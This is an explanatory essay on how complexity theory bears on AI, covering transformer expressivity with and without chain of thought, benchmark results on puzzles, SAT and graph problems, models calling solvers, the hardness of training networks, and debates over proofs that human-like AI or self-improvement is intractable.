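Changing the formula sometimes helps more than changing the solver. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, took a program its team had written for a 2025 programming contest and had language models rewrite the part that translates the contest problem into SAT. The program became up to ten times faster and could handle large instances that it couldn't before.

AI agents can quickly write good optimisation programs for problems where nobody has had years to perfect a rival program. At the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals in 2025, an OpenAI system worked alone for ten hours under the same conditions as the human finalists and came second, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). Programs in AtCoder's heuristic contests typically run for two to ten seconds per instance, which leaves little time for search.

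Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?*, gave agents harder tests, with large instances, longer running times and strong human-written solvers as the baseline. Their four agents included OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6 Astra. The results depended on the problem and on what the agents had to start from:

- In flow-shop scheduling, where every job passes through the same machines in the same order, programs that agents wrote from scratch beat the human-written ones in the comparison.
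- On the travelling salesman problem and two industrial problems from the ROADEF optimisation competitions, programs written from scratch were far behind the expert solvers.
- When the agents started from an existing expert solver, they often improved it, and in several problem areas the gains carried over to instances they had not seen.

For the travelling salesman problem, the existing solver was EAX, the method behind Nagata's record for the World Tour. The agents improved on the original version, but no more than simply changing one of its settings would have.

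## What language models can compute, and how they fare as problems grow

A coding agent that writes a solver leaves the search to an ordinary program. A language model can also try to solve an instance itself by reasoning about it in text. What it can solve this way depends on how much it can write before answering, which researchers have studied through both theorems and measurements.

### What one pass can compute

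Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each as a list of numbers. These lists go through a fixed number of layers, and one trip through all the layers is called a pass. In each layer, an operation called attention combines information from different tokens, and then a small network updates each list separately. The last layer's output determines the next token.

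A longer input gets more computation per pass, because it has more tokens, but it doesn't get more layers. In a model with 100 layers, a pass can combine information at most 100 times in succession, whether the input has a hundred tokens or a million.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) turned this observation into a theorem in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*. They assume that a transformer reading n tokens stores each number in about log n bits, enough to identify any position in the input. Under this assumption, a constant-depth threshold circuit can compute anything the transformer computes in one pass. A threshold gate counts its true inputs and compares the count with a set number. "Constant depth" means that the longest chain of gates does not get longer as the input grows, although the number of gates may grow polynomially.

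Constant-depth threshold circuits can add, multiply and sort. Theorists believe these circuits can't handle tasks in which many steps each depend on the one before. Suppose five cups stand in a row and someone reads out a list of swaps. A person can easily find the final order by making one swap at a time. But if these circuits could do this for lists of every length, they would be much more powerful than theorists think. Merrill and Sabharwal also list AI planning, SAT and solving systems of linear equations as tasks that are probably out of reach.

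Several of these tasks are in P, so the limit on a single pass is much tighter than any limit that follows from NP-hardness. But like NP-hardness, the single-pass limit applies only to sufficiently large inputs, so a model may follow 20 swaps in one pass and fail at 2,000.

In *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026), Davis, Haller and colleagues trained a language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, to output completed Sudoku grids without written reasoning. Its accuracy fell as the number of blank cells grew, from 98.6% with one blank to 84.1% with four, 55.9% with 16 and 8.7% with 32. It solved none of 256 hard puzzles with about 56 blanks. The model was small and had only 1,000 training puzzles, so a larger one would probably do better at each size.

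### What written reasoning adds

The theorem about single passes does not cover a model that reads its own output. In a chain of thought, the model writes intermediate text before its answer, computing each new token in a new pass that can use all the earlier text. The text serves as memory, and longer text allows more successive steps. In the cup puzzle, the model can write down the new order after each swap, so each line requires only a simple update.

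Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much computing power a chain of thought adds. They construct a transformer that simulates a Turing machine by writing one token per step. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbol it writes and the direction it moves. The transformer reads the machine's current memory cell by using attention to find the last token that wrote to it. A chain of t tokens can therefore carry out t steps of any program for such a machine. Conversely, a conventional computer can reproduce a chain of t tokens on an input of length n in about t² + n² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors.

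| Tokens written before the answer | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only what constant-depth threshold circuits can |
| About log n | At most what a program with about log n bits of memory can |
| About n | Anything a machine with a fixed number of states can, including the cup puzzle |
| About n² | Also whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets |
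| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

The result in the last row limits what language models can do with NP-hard problems. If a model could solve every SAT instance after writing polynomially many tokens, a conventional computer could simulate it in polynomial time, and P would equal NP. The Satisfiability Hypothesis, which replaced ETH, would imply a stronger limit. Simulating a model as it writes t tokens takes only about t² steps, so for every ε above 0, some formulas with n variables would require more than 2^(n^(1−ε)) tokens.

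*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer can evaluate any circuit with T gates using a chain of T tokens. The result allows a different transformer for each input size, so the weights can contain advice, meaning extra information that depends only on the input's size. Even with advice, polynomially many tokens are probably not enough to solve SAT, because the Karp–Lipton theorem shows that the polynomial hierarchy would then collapse.

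These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but they don't show that training would find them. The Turing machine construction also uses an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified architecture. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that such choices can significantly change what a transformer can compute. Real models also have a fixed context window, the maximum amount of text they can take into account. The survey gives the example of 256,000 tokens, which is enough for an exhaustive search over about 18 variables at one token per assignment.

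### The claim that costly tasks must fail

Sikka and Sikka (2025) reached a much stronger conclusion in *Hallucination Stations*. They state as a theorem that a language model, or an agent based on one, "will unavoidably hallucinate" if its prompt of N tokens contains a task whose complexity is n^3 or higher, with n smaller than N. They start from the number of operations in one pass, which is about N² × d when each token is a list of d numbers. This number doesn't depend on the prompt's content. A small Llama model, for example, performs exactly 109,243,372,873 operations on any prompt of 17 tokens. The time hierarchy theorem implies that some problems need more than N² × d steps, so Sikka and Sikka conclude that a language model can't solve them.

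However, N² × d is the amount of computation in one pass, and a model makes another pass for every token it writes, so a 10,000-token chain of thought takes 10,000 passes. The argument therefore applies only to a model that has to answer immediately, not to one that can reason for as long as the task requires.

Sikka and Sikka briefly give two reasons why they think reasoning models don't escape the limit. The first is that each step still has the same low complexity. But Merrill and Sabharwal had already proved that a sequence of such steps can carry out any polynomial-time computation, just as a processor runs complicated programs by executing simple instructions. The second is that token budgets are far too small for many complex tasks. This is true of tasks that need exponentially many steps, but a cubic algorithm with n = 20 needs only about 8,000, which would fit in a current model's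 budget.

The examples in the paper don't support the theorem well either:

- Listing every string of k tokens from a vocabulary of two produces 2^k strings, so any computer needs exponential time just to print them. Sikka and Sikka extend the claim to counting the strings, but that only requires calculating 2^k.
- Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n^3 steps with the schoolbook method. But a prompt containing both matrices has at least 2n^2 tokens, so a single pass already performs more than n^4 operations. Constant-depth threshold circuits can also multiply matrices.
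- Checking that a tour of 20 cities is the shortest would mean comparing it with about 6 × 10^16 others, provided that the checker may not use bounds or other shortcuts. Bellman's method and the solver Concorde both take such shortcuts.

An agent that can run programs isn't limited to the operations in its own passes, so the theorem doesn't hold for such agents, even if they write very little. Sikka and Sikka mention that systems combining a language model with other components can do more.

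### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Sikka and Sikka cite an experiment by researchers at Apple as support. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tested models on four puzzles that can be made larger step by step: Tower of Hanoi, a checker-jumping puzzle, a block-stacking puzzle and a river crossing. It compared models that write a long chain of thought, such as DeepSeek's R1, with similar models that don't, such as DeepSeek's V3. On small puzzles, the models without long reasoning did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, the accuracy of both kinds of model fell to zero.

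A reply soon followed, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus. It objects that the tests did not separate reasoning from the ability to produce a long output, that some of the puzzles were impossible, and that solution length is a poor measure of difficulty. The impossible puzzles were river crossings, in which pairs of people must cross in a boat under rules about who may be left together. If the boat holds three people, no solution exists for six or more pairs, so no model could score on them.

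The objection about length is clearest for Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as storage, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks has 2^n − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks and 1,048,575 for 20. Yet a program of a few lines can print all the moves:

1. Move the top n − 1 disks to the spare peg, using this same procedure.
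2. Move the largest disk to the target peg.
3. Move the n − 1 disks from the spare peg onto the largest disk, again using this procedure.

The program that solves the Tower of Hanoi never has to choose between alternatives or undo a move. It takes exponential time only because the list of moves is exponentially long. At ten tokens per move, the 20-disk solution would fill about ten million tokens. The solution to a hard SAT instance with 100 variables is just a list of 100 values, but finding it may take a long search. A model's failure on large Hanoi puzzles is therefore poor evidence of how it would do on NP-hard problems.

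Output limits don't fully explain the failures, though. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) had models attempt Tower of Hanoi in stages or in a dialogue between agents, and both approaches consistently failed from about eight disks, or 255 moves. The models also used far fewer tokens on puzzles they could not handle. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) let a model make each move through a tool and see the new position before choosing the next, but accuracy still collapsed at the same point.

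In both experiments the model still had to choose every move itself. To have an even chance of making 1,023 correct moves in a row, it needs an error rate below about 0.07% per move. Later in 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues solved the 20-disk puzzle without an error by asking for one move at a time and repeating each question until one answer led the others by a set number of votes. If a single answer is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, requiring a five-vote lead lowers the error rate to about one in ten billion per move.

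Voting works here because a simple rule determines each move. If a polynomial-time rule could always give a correct value for the next variable in a SAT problem, P would equal NP.

### Puzzles and long calculations in 2026

Newer models have since overtaken those of 2025. In April 2026, Davis and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro 200 very hard Sudoku puzzles and 200 mazes, and none solved any. In October they tested newer models on three kinds of puzzle, 50 of each, with a limit of 100,000 tokens and one hour per puzzle. The table shows the share solved and the average number of tokens used.

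| Puzzle | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowflake Sudoku (six digits, irregular layouts) | 100% (3,797) | 100% (2,303) | 96% (2,447) |
| Sudoku-Extreme (standard grids that need long deductions) | 54% (50,794) | 68% (28,336) | 44% (18,797) |
| Shortest path through a 30 × 30 maze | 26% (14,319) | 26% (11,906) | 12% (11,457) |

Some of the Sudoku failures were due to the set-up. Opus reached the token limit on 14 puzzles and solved 27 of the other 36. The two GPT models lost 6 and 11 puzzles to provider errors.

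The models did worst on the mazes, although complexity theory would suggest that mazes are easier than Sudoku. Sudoku on grids of unlimited size is NP-complete, whereas finding a shortest path is in P, and a simple program can do it by exploring outwards from the start. The models often returned a valid path that was too long, and each model also produced 16 to 18 malformed grids, almost always with a row one character short. For a model that works in text, difficulty depends on how many small details it must track, as well as how much searching the problem requires.

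*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) measured the effect of calculation length separately. In its task, a hidden formula consists of many terms. The model receives the terms found so far and 32 examples of the formula's output, and must find the next term. This means picking three of 12 variables, so a random guess succeeds once in 220 attempts. The model first has to remove the effect of every known term from every example. With 255 known terms, this takes about 8,000 small checks, which a program finishes almost instantly.

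| Known terms | GPT-5.6 Sol, text only | GPT-5.6 Sol, running code | Claude Opus 4.8, text only | Claude Opus 4.8, running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 50 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Four of the six failures by GPT-5.6 Sol in the last row were server errors. In another test, with smaller models, Koplow and colleagues left a working program in the conversation but no longer let the models run it. The models had the right method but could not carry it out reliably in text, and their accuracy on the next term fell to 0.4% or less.

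### Graphs and logical formulas

Models also do worse on graph problems as the graphs grow. In *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems* (2026), most models answered fewer than half the questions correctly once a graph had more than 120 nodes. Accuracy also fell when only the description of the graph got longer, so part of the decline comes from the length of the text.

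*Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares reasoning in text with writing code. On its harder problems, two models that reasoned in text scored 72.5% and 82.5% on graphs with ten points, but only 5% each on graphs with 10,000. Two models that wrote code still scored 31.2% and 37.5% at the larger size. Running code handles most of the extra work that a large input creates, but the model still has to understand the problem and choose a correct algorithm.

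The detailed SAT measurements come from models released in 2025 or earlier, so only the pattern is still of interest. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) tested 12 models on random 3-SAT formulas with 75 variables and different numbers of clauses per variable. Most models answered "satisfiable" for nearly every formula. They were therefore almost always right at 3.5 clauses per variable, where nearly all formulas are satisfiable, and almost always wrong at five or more. The number of decisions the models reported also showed no clear peak near 4.27 clauses per variable, where random 3-SAT is hardest for solvers.

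Zhang and colleagues kept such guessing from scoring well by making pairs of nearly identical formulas, one satisfiable and one not, and counting a pair only if the model got both right. Always answering "satisfiable" then scores zero, and random guessing scores 25%. GPT-5 got 79% of pairs right with 25 variables and 35% with 50 variables, where about 80% of the runs timed out. It still did well with 50 variables on 2-SAT, which has two literals per clause and is in P. A standard SAT solver decides 3-SAT formulas of this size almost immediately.

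Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?*, compared NP-complete problems with close relatives in P, such as colouring a graph with three colours and with two. Each of 12 models had to write a program for each problem. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 94.4% of the polynomial problems and 68.4% of the NP-complete ones. The 12 models averaged 63.8% and 35.4%. AI agents had already rewritten the problem statements to hide familiar textbook wording and make a panel of models fail. This lowered these scores by about 30 percentage points on the polynomial problems and 20 on the NP-complete ones, which suggests that models often solve easy problems by recognising them.

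Giving the programs ten times as much running time raised accuracy on the NP-complete problems only from 28.5% to 31.9%. Sayeedi and colleagues conclude that faulty programs cause more failures than slow ones. The time test is weak evidence for this, because a tenfold increase lets exhaustive search handle only about three more variables. Better evidence is that crashes and other runtime errors made up 44.1% of the failures on NP-complete problems, and nearly half of those errors came from malformed or incomplete code. Better programming would fix many of these failures without any advance on the underlying problems.

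### When the model calls a solver

A model can also translate an instance into a formal language and pass it to an exact solver. The limits on written reasoning then apply only to the translation, and the search is subject to the solver's own limits. For example, plain clause learning cannot feasibly solve a large pigeonhole problem, even if the model translates it correctly.

*From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on logic-grid puzzles, in which clues such as "the doctor lives left of the red house" determine who lives where and owns what. A language model turns each clue into a function call. A solver for the exact cover problem, which is NP-complete, then searches for a grid that satisfies all the clues. Each puzzle has exactly one solution, so the system can detect errors by checking how many the solver finds. It sends the model feedback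 that its translation is too strict if there are none, or too loose if there are several.

The table shows the share of puzzles that Qwen3 Instruct, a 30-billion-parameter model, solved. A puzzle's size is the number of ways to fill in its grid before considering any clues.

| Possible grids | Model alone | Model with solver |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10^3 | 99.4% | 98.4% |
| 10^3 to 10^6 | 95.7% | 97.5% |
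| 10^6 to 10^10 | 55.0% | 92.5% |
| 10^10 to 10^18 | 6.5% | 88.5% |
| 10^18 to 10^30 | 0.8% | 52.1% |
| 10^30 to 10^50 | 0% | 38.8% |

The limit was 4,096 tokens per answer in the first four rows and 30,720 in the last two, so a larger budget would probably have helped the model without the solver on the medium-sized puzzles. With the solver, accuracy still falls as puzzles grow, because a larger puzzle has more clues to translate and one serious mistake can spoil the result. Accuracy falls less for models that translate better. With the solver, gpt-oss-20b solved 94.2% and 70.6% of the puzzles in the two largest groups.

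Finding exactly one solution doesn't prove that the model translated the puzzle correctly. If the model translates "left of" as "directly left of", the solver may still find exactly one grid, which may be wrong. Checking that grid against the translated clues can't reveal the error, because the translated clues contain it.

*Formalize, Don't Optimize* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured such errors on 4,577 instances of 100 scheduling, packing and similar problems. When GPT-5.3-Codex used Python to formulate the problems for the solver OR-Tools, its programs returned an answer within 256 seconds for 78.6% of the instances and a correct answer for 70.2%, so about one returned answer in nine was wrong. When the model wrote its own search in plain Python, almost one in five was wrong. With the specialised modelling language MiniZinc, only about one in 13 was wrong, but the programs solved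 just 52.2% of the instances. The MiniZinc programs also used OR-Tools, so the gap of 18 percentage points between the two approaches came from how well the model could express the problems in each language.

Asking the models to make their programs efficient produced median speed-ups of only 3% to 12% and sometimes introduced errors. For DeepSeek-V3.2 with OR-Tools, the share of correct answers fell from 43.9% to 36.5%. One cause was that models added limits they had not proved. If a model limits the schedule to 40 hours when the shortest possible one takes 42, the solver will report that no schedule exists. Wang and colleagues recommend using language models mainly to state the variables, constraints and goal, and separately checking any shortcut a model adds.

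### What longer reasoning costs

Longer reasoning helps most when a model would otherwise run out of tokens. In the logic-grid experiment, with 4,096 tokens, gpt-oss-20b made usable translations in a single attempt for only 8% of the puzzles with 10^10 to 10^18 possible grids. With 30,720 tokens, it succeeded on 86% of the puzzles in the next larger size group.

Repeated attempts help less than a model's average success rate would suggest. The small model that Davis and colleagues trained on Sudoku solved 8.7% of puzzles with 32 blanks on a single attempt. If each attempt had an independent 8.7% chance of success on every puzzle, 32 attempts would solve about 95% of the puzzles. They solved only 16.4%, because the model solved some puzzles often and most of them never. It solved none of the hardest puzzles in 32 attempts.

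In the October tests, Sudoku-Extreme puzzles took 8 to 13 times as many tokens as Snowflake puzzles and cost between $0.19 and $1.42 per attempt, or about $0.43 to $2.09 per puzzle solved. Davis and colleagues trained a specialised network with only 800,000 parameters that alternates learned deductions with guesses. It solved 99.999% of 422,786 Sudoku-Extreme puzzles.

Searching by generating text is expensive. Claude Opus 5.5 cost about $20 per million tokens in these tests. If each step of a search took one token, a billion steps would cost $20,000, while an ordinary processor can do a billion simple steps in about a second. The computation per token also rises as the text gets longer, because attention processes all the earlier text. It therefore makes sense for a model with access to a computer to run the search there.

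## Whether building more capable AI is itself intractable

Complexity arguments apply to building AI systems as well as to the problems those systems might solve. Training a network is a search for good weights, and designing a more capable successor is also a search. If these searches are intractable, very capable AI may never exist.

### Fitting a small network exactly

In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest studied a network with n inputs and only three nodes, two hidden and one output. Each node outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any weights and thresholds make this network classify a given list of examples correctly.

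Their proof translates the problem of dividing people into two teams so that no trio on a given list ends up entirely on one team. Each person becomes an input, and the training examples are as follows:

1. With every input off, the answer must be "yes".
2. With one person's input on, the answer must be "no".
3. With the inputs of a listed trio on, the answer must be "yes".

Some extra examples force the output node to output "yes" only if both hidden nodes do. For each person alone, at least one hidden node must then output "no", and that node determines the person's team. If one node output "no" for each member of a trio alone, their negative weights would add up and it would output "no" for the trio too, which breaks the third rule. Weights that fit the examples therefore exist exactly when a valid division into teams does.

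This hardness depends on keeping the network small. With one hidden node per example, suitable weights always exist and are easy to construct. Blum and Rivest themselves noted that a more powerful network can make a training problem easier. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave random labels to 50,000 small photographs, and standard networks with over a million weights learned every label. This needed only the usual training method, gradient descent, which repeatedly changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error fastest.

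Theorists can partly explain this. In a very wide network, a tiny change to each weight is enough to fit the data, and the output changes almost in proportion to changes that small. The error surface is then shaped roughly like a bowl, and gradient descent reaches the bottom. But fitting the data easily does not mean that learning is easy, because a network that has memorised random labels has learned nothing it can use on new photographs.

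### Functions that training cannot find

Learning can be hard even when the learner may use a network of any shape. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant proved in 1989 that no efficient method can learn every small logical formula, or every shallow network of threshold nodes, if certain cryptographic problems such as breaking RSA are hard. Anyone with a public key can encrypt messages to produce unlimited pairs of coded and original text, so a method that learned decryption from these pairs would break the system. If the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 turn out to affect RSA, the assumption behind this version of the proof may fail, but the same reasoning works with other ciphers. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) traces the idea back to Valiant's first paper on learning, in 1984, and explains that theorists start from cryptography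 because learning concerns random examples, and that kind of hardness is difficult to derive from a worst-case assumption such as P ≠ NP.

Parities are a simpler example. Suppose a machine has 100 switches, and its light is on when an odd number of switches in some secret set are on. A little over 100 random examples are usually enough to find the set by solving linear equations. Gradient descent fails on the same problem, because even a guessed set that differs from the secret one by a single switch predicts the light correctly exactly half the time.

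The failure has a short proof, according to *The subset parity learning problem*, an essay on the subject. One standard version starts from the fact that there are 2^100 possible secret sets and that the answers for any two of them are uncorrelated. The gradient can therefore have a noticeable correlation with only a few of them. For a typical set, the part of the gradient that depends on the secret is about 2^−50 of the whole, and averaging out the random variation between examples would take around 2^100 of them. (The proof assumes gradients averaged over many examples or computed with limited precision. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon have shown that training on one example at a time can in principle imitate any efficient learning method, if someone designs the network for that purpose.)

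If the light also gives a wrong answer 10% of the time, solving linear equations fails too, because each elimination step combines the errors. No polynomial-time method is known for learning these noisy parities, and cryptographers have built systems that rely on this problem being hard.

Text and photographs differ from parities because a network can predict them better after learning only part of their structure. A network that has learned only which words are common already predicts text better than chance, and learning which words tend to follow one another improves it further. Gradient descent can therefore make progress at each stage. This account is plausible but incomplete. Nobody has a general way to test, before training, whether a dataset has enough of this structure. The theory of very wide networks doesn't fill the gap, because it describes networks whose weights barely change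 during training, whereas in practice the weights change a lot and the network develops new internal features. Theorists also can't fully explain why, among all the weights that fit the training data, gradient descent tends to find ones that work on new data.

### A proof about human-like behaviour

Kearns and Valiant's result covers broad classes of functions, but leaves open whether human behaviour is as hard to learn as the hardest of them. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) argues that it is. The paper claims to prove that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable", and concludes that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a decoy.

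They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can observe as many examples of human behaviour as she likes, without errors, and may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented. The formal problem, AI-by-Learning, has these parts:

- A situation s is a string of n bits. Out of a set B of possible behaviours, a smaller set B_s counts as human-like in that situation.
- The engineer receives a size limit K and a way of drawing random pairs of situations and behaviours from a distribution D.
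- She must find a program of length at most K that, in a random situation, picks a human-like behaviour with probability at least |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).
- She needs to succeed only with probability δ(n). Both ε and δ may be small, as long as they shrink no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d.

The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of random guessing. If two of eight behaviours are human-like, guessing succeeds 25% of the time, and a program that succeeds 26% of the time may be good enough. Van Rooij and colleagues set the requirement this low so that the real task would be at least as hard as the formal one. They also assume that human thought is a form of computation, which implies that a suitable program exists.

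Their proof relies on a theorem by Hirahara, in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, from 2022. In the form they use, the input is a source of random strings, each labelled 0 or 1, and one of two things is true. Either some efficient program of size at most k always predicts the label, or no program of that size beats a coin flip by more than a negligible amount. Telling the two cases apart is NP-hard. The proof shows how a fast method for AI-by-Learning would do it:

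1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and set K = k.
2. Run the learning method several times.
3. Test each program it produces on fresh samples and keep the best one.
4. If that program clearly beats a coin flip, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

If a perfect program exists, at least one run of the method will almost certainly find a program that beats a coin flip. If none exists, no run can produce one. A fast learning method would therefore solve an NP-hard problem. Because Hirahara's reduction uses randomness, this is a contradiction only if NP problems have no fast randomised algorithms. That assumption is at least as strong as P ≠ NP, but Van Rooij and colleagues present their conclusion as unconditional.

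### Where the proof fails

The reduction needs a learning method that works for every distribution a program can sample from efficiently, because Hirahara's strings and labels could come from any of them, but Dr. Ingenia needs a method only for the distribution of human behaviour. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that D stands for human behaviour in the main text but for an arbitrary distribution in the proof. With an arbitrary D, the theorem shows only that some efficiently computable functions are hard to learn, which theorists have known since Valiant's work, and nobody has reduced Hirahara's problem to learning human behaviour.

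Guerzhoy illustrates this by replacing human behaviour with photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection for testing image recognition. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that recognising these photographs is intractable, although neural networks learned to do it in 2012. It would even show that telling bright images from dark ones is intractable. The mistake is like calling a particular formula intractable because SAT is NP-complete, without checking whether the formula has only two literals per clause, which would make it easy to solve.

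The same gap undermines the claim that the formal task's difficulty is a lower bound on the real task's. Van Rooij and colleagues made the engineer's task easier by giving her perfect data, but harder by requiring a method that works for every distribution. The formal task may therefore be harder than the real one.

Language models also pose a problem for the conclusion. Van Rooij and colleagues write that AI systems produced in practice necessarily miss even the low standard in the theorem. But continuing a text is a human behaviour, and language models match the writer's next token far more often than the once in 50,000 attempts expected from random guessing with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. No number of successes at fixed lengths can refute an asymptotic theorem, but these successes do count against applying it to human behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues answer that apparent human-likeness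 disappears under rigorous testing. Large errors on such tests would show that a system isn't fully human-like, but it could still do better than chance.

Someone might try to repair the proof by finding a part of human behaviour that provably can't be learned. For example, people can follow any algorithm with pen and paper, including one that encrypts a message. Guerzhoy replies that the written intermediate steps would be part of the data and could make learning easier. If a person used a secret random key and the data left it out, no learner could predict the result, but predicting it isn't a natural or interesting part of imitating people. It is also unclear whether people actually carry out arbitrary algorithms. If they mostly carry out known ones, the training data may already contain code for those.

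A repaired proof would need to define human-like behaviour precisely and account for the built-in preferences of learning systems. Convolutional networks, for instance, look for the same small patterns everywhere in an image, which makes photographs easier to learn from. Guerzhoy claims only that the paper hasn't shown human behaviour to be intractable to learn, not that it is tractable. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), which sorts sceptical arguments by the computational limit they invoke, also treats the proof as flawed. Hirahara's theorem and the reduction from it may both be correct, but they don't support a conclusion about human-like AI.

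### Naam's model of self-improvement

Even if people can train AI systems that match their makers, it might become increasingly hard for those systems to produce better ones. Ramez Naam made this argument in two posts that Gwern quotes. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows as the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor only √2, or about 1.41, times as intelligent as the team, which is about 70% of the AI's own level. Naam took the exponent by analogy from computational chemistry, where the fastest and least accurate methods scale as N^2.

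The example doesn't fit its own rule, because if an AI at level 2 can design only level √2, a team at level 1 can design only level 1 and could not have built the AI at level 2. Naam's second post uses a more consistent scale, on which intelligence means the ability to do AI research and a designer at level 1 can create an AI at level 2. If the difficulty of designing an AI at level I is I^k, a designer at level I produces a successor at level 2 × I^(1/k). The table shows four generations, starting from a human team at level 1.

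| Difficulty of level I | First AI | Second | Third | Fourth | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| √I | 2 | 8 | 128 | 32,768 | none |
| I | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | none |
| I^2 | 2 | 2.83 | 3.36 | 3.67 | 4 |
| I^3 | 2 | 2.52 | 2.72 | 2.79 | 2.83 |
| e^I | 2 | 2.69 | 2.99 | 3.10 | 3.15 |

Naam is right that, on these assumptions, progress reaches a ceiling if difficulty grows as any power greater than one. Gwern objects that the ceiling need not be low. A process that stops at four times the original team's ability would still have large consequences.

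The ceiling also depends on every generation having the same resources. Suppose difficulty grows as I^2, but each generation of designers has twice the computing power and time of the one before, and twice the resources do twice the work. The levels are then 2, 4, 8 and 16, the same as with linear difficulty. Gwern makes the general point that the same curve can mean that each doubling of intelligence takes more resources, not that intelligence has a limit. Under quadratic difficulty, going from level 8 to level 16 takes eight times the resources of going from 1 to 2. Whether progress continues then depends on how fast the available chips, energy and money grow.

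Another assumption is that every designer starts from nothing. Gwern notes that an AI could match its own level with almost no work by copying itself, so a successor at 70% makes little sense. Suppose a designer only has to do the additional work, meaning the difference between the new level's difficulty and the old one's. With quadratic difficulty and fixed resources, the levels are 2, 3.16, 4.41 and 5.72, eventually rising by about 1.5 per generation. Reusing earlier work removes the ceiling for every row in the table, including the exponential one, although progress in the last two rows keeps slowing. Acceleration still requires difficulty that grows more slowly than I^2, such as linear difficulty, which gives exponential growth.

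The exponent is also meaningless without a scale for intelligence. On a test score or an IQ-like scale, "twice as intelligent" has no known meaning, and stretching the scale unevenly could turn a quadratic law into a linear one. Measuring intelligence by research output avoids this problem but requires a way to measure research output. Complexity theory cannot supply the exponent, because "designing a mind of level I" is not a problem with defined instances and answers.

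### Hard subproblems in hardware and software

Parts of AI development involve NP-hard problems. Chip designers have to place millions of components so that the wires between them are short. A compiler has to assign a program's values to a processor's few fast storage slots so that values in use at the same time get different slots, which is a form of graph colouring. Packing data with different sizes and lifetimes into the least memory is also NP-hard. Self-improvement would soon stall if it required optimal solutions to these problems.

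Building more capable AI doesn't require optimal designs, and engineers have never had them. In 2003 Jason Cong and colleagues created artificial chip-layout problems for which the shortest possible wiring length was known, and found that the leading programs used roughly one and a half to two times as much wiring. The industry still kept producing faster chips, because a new design only has to be better than the last one. The part of the gap that heuristics can't close limits the gain from better layouts but doesn't stop progress elsewhere.

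AI already contributes such improvements. Google reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had made an important piece of code for training its Gemini models 23% faster, which cut their total training time by 1%. The total fell much less because that code accounts for only a small part of training time, and even a perfect solution to a small step saves little overall. This is a better argument for diminishing returns than NP-hardness is.

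### Measuring AI that does AI research

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) directly measured one part of research ability, designing experiments and interpreting their results. AI models were given eight open-ended tasks, such as selecting training data or training a language model. Each model did only the design and interpretation, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments on a single graphics processor for up to 40 hours of computation. Each of 24 human experts worked on one of the tasks under the same conditions, and the best expert attempt on each task became the baseline. A model that reaches a given score with half the computation the baseline expert needed has a compute multiplier of 2.

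The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Among leading models, the multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that. The quality of the final result doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, on a scale where a naive solution scores 0 and the expert scores 1.

These growth rates can't be used to estimate Naam's exponent. At these rates, efficiency grows about tenfold in ten months, while the final score grows only 1.6 times. If the score measured intelligence, this would suggest steeply diminishing returns, with difficulty growing as about the fifth power of intelligence. But before December 2025 the two measures grew at almost the same rate, which would suggest an exponent near 1, and a law of nature would be unlikely to change that abruptly. The scores are also on a different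 arbitrary scale for each task.

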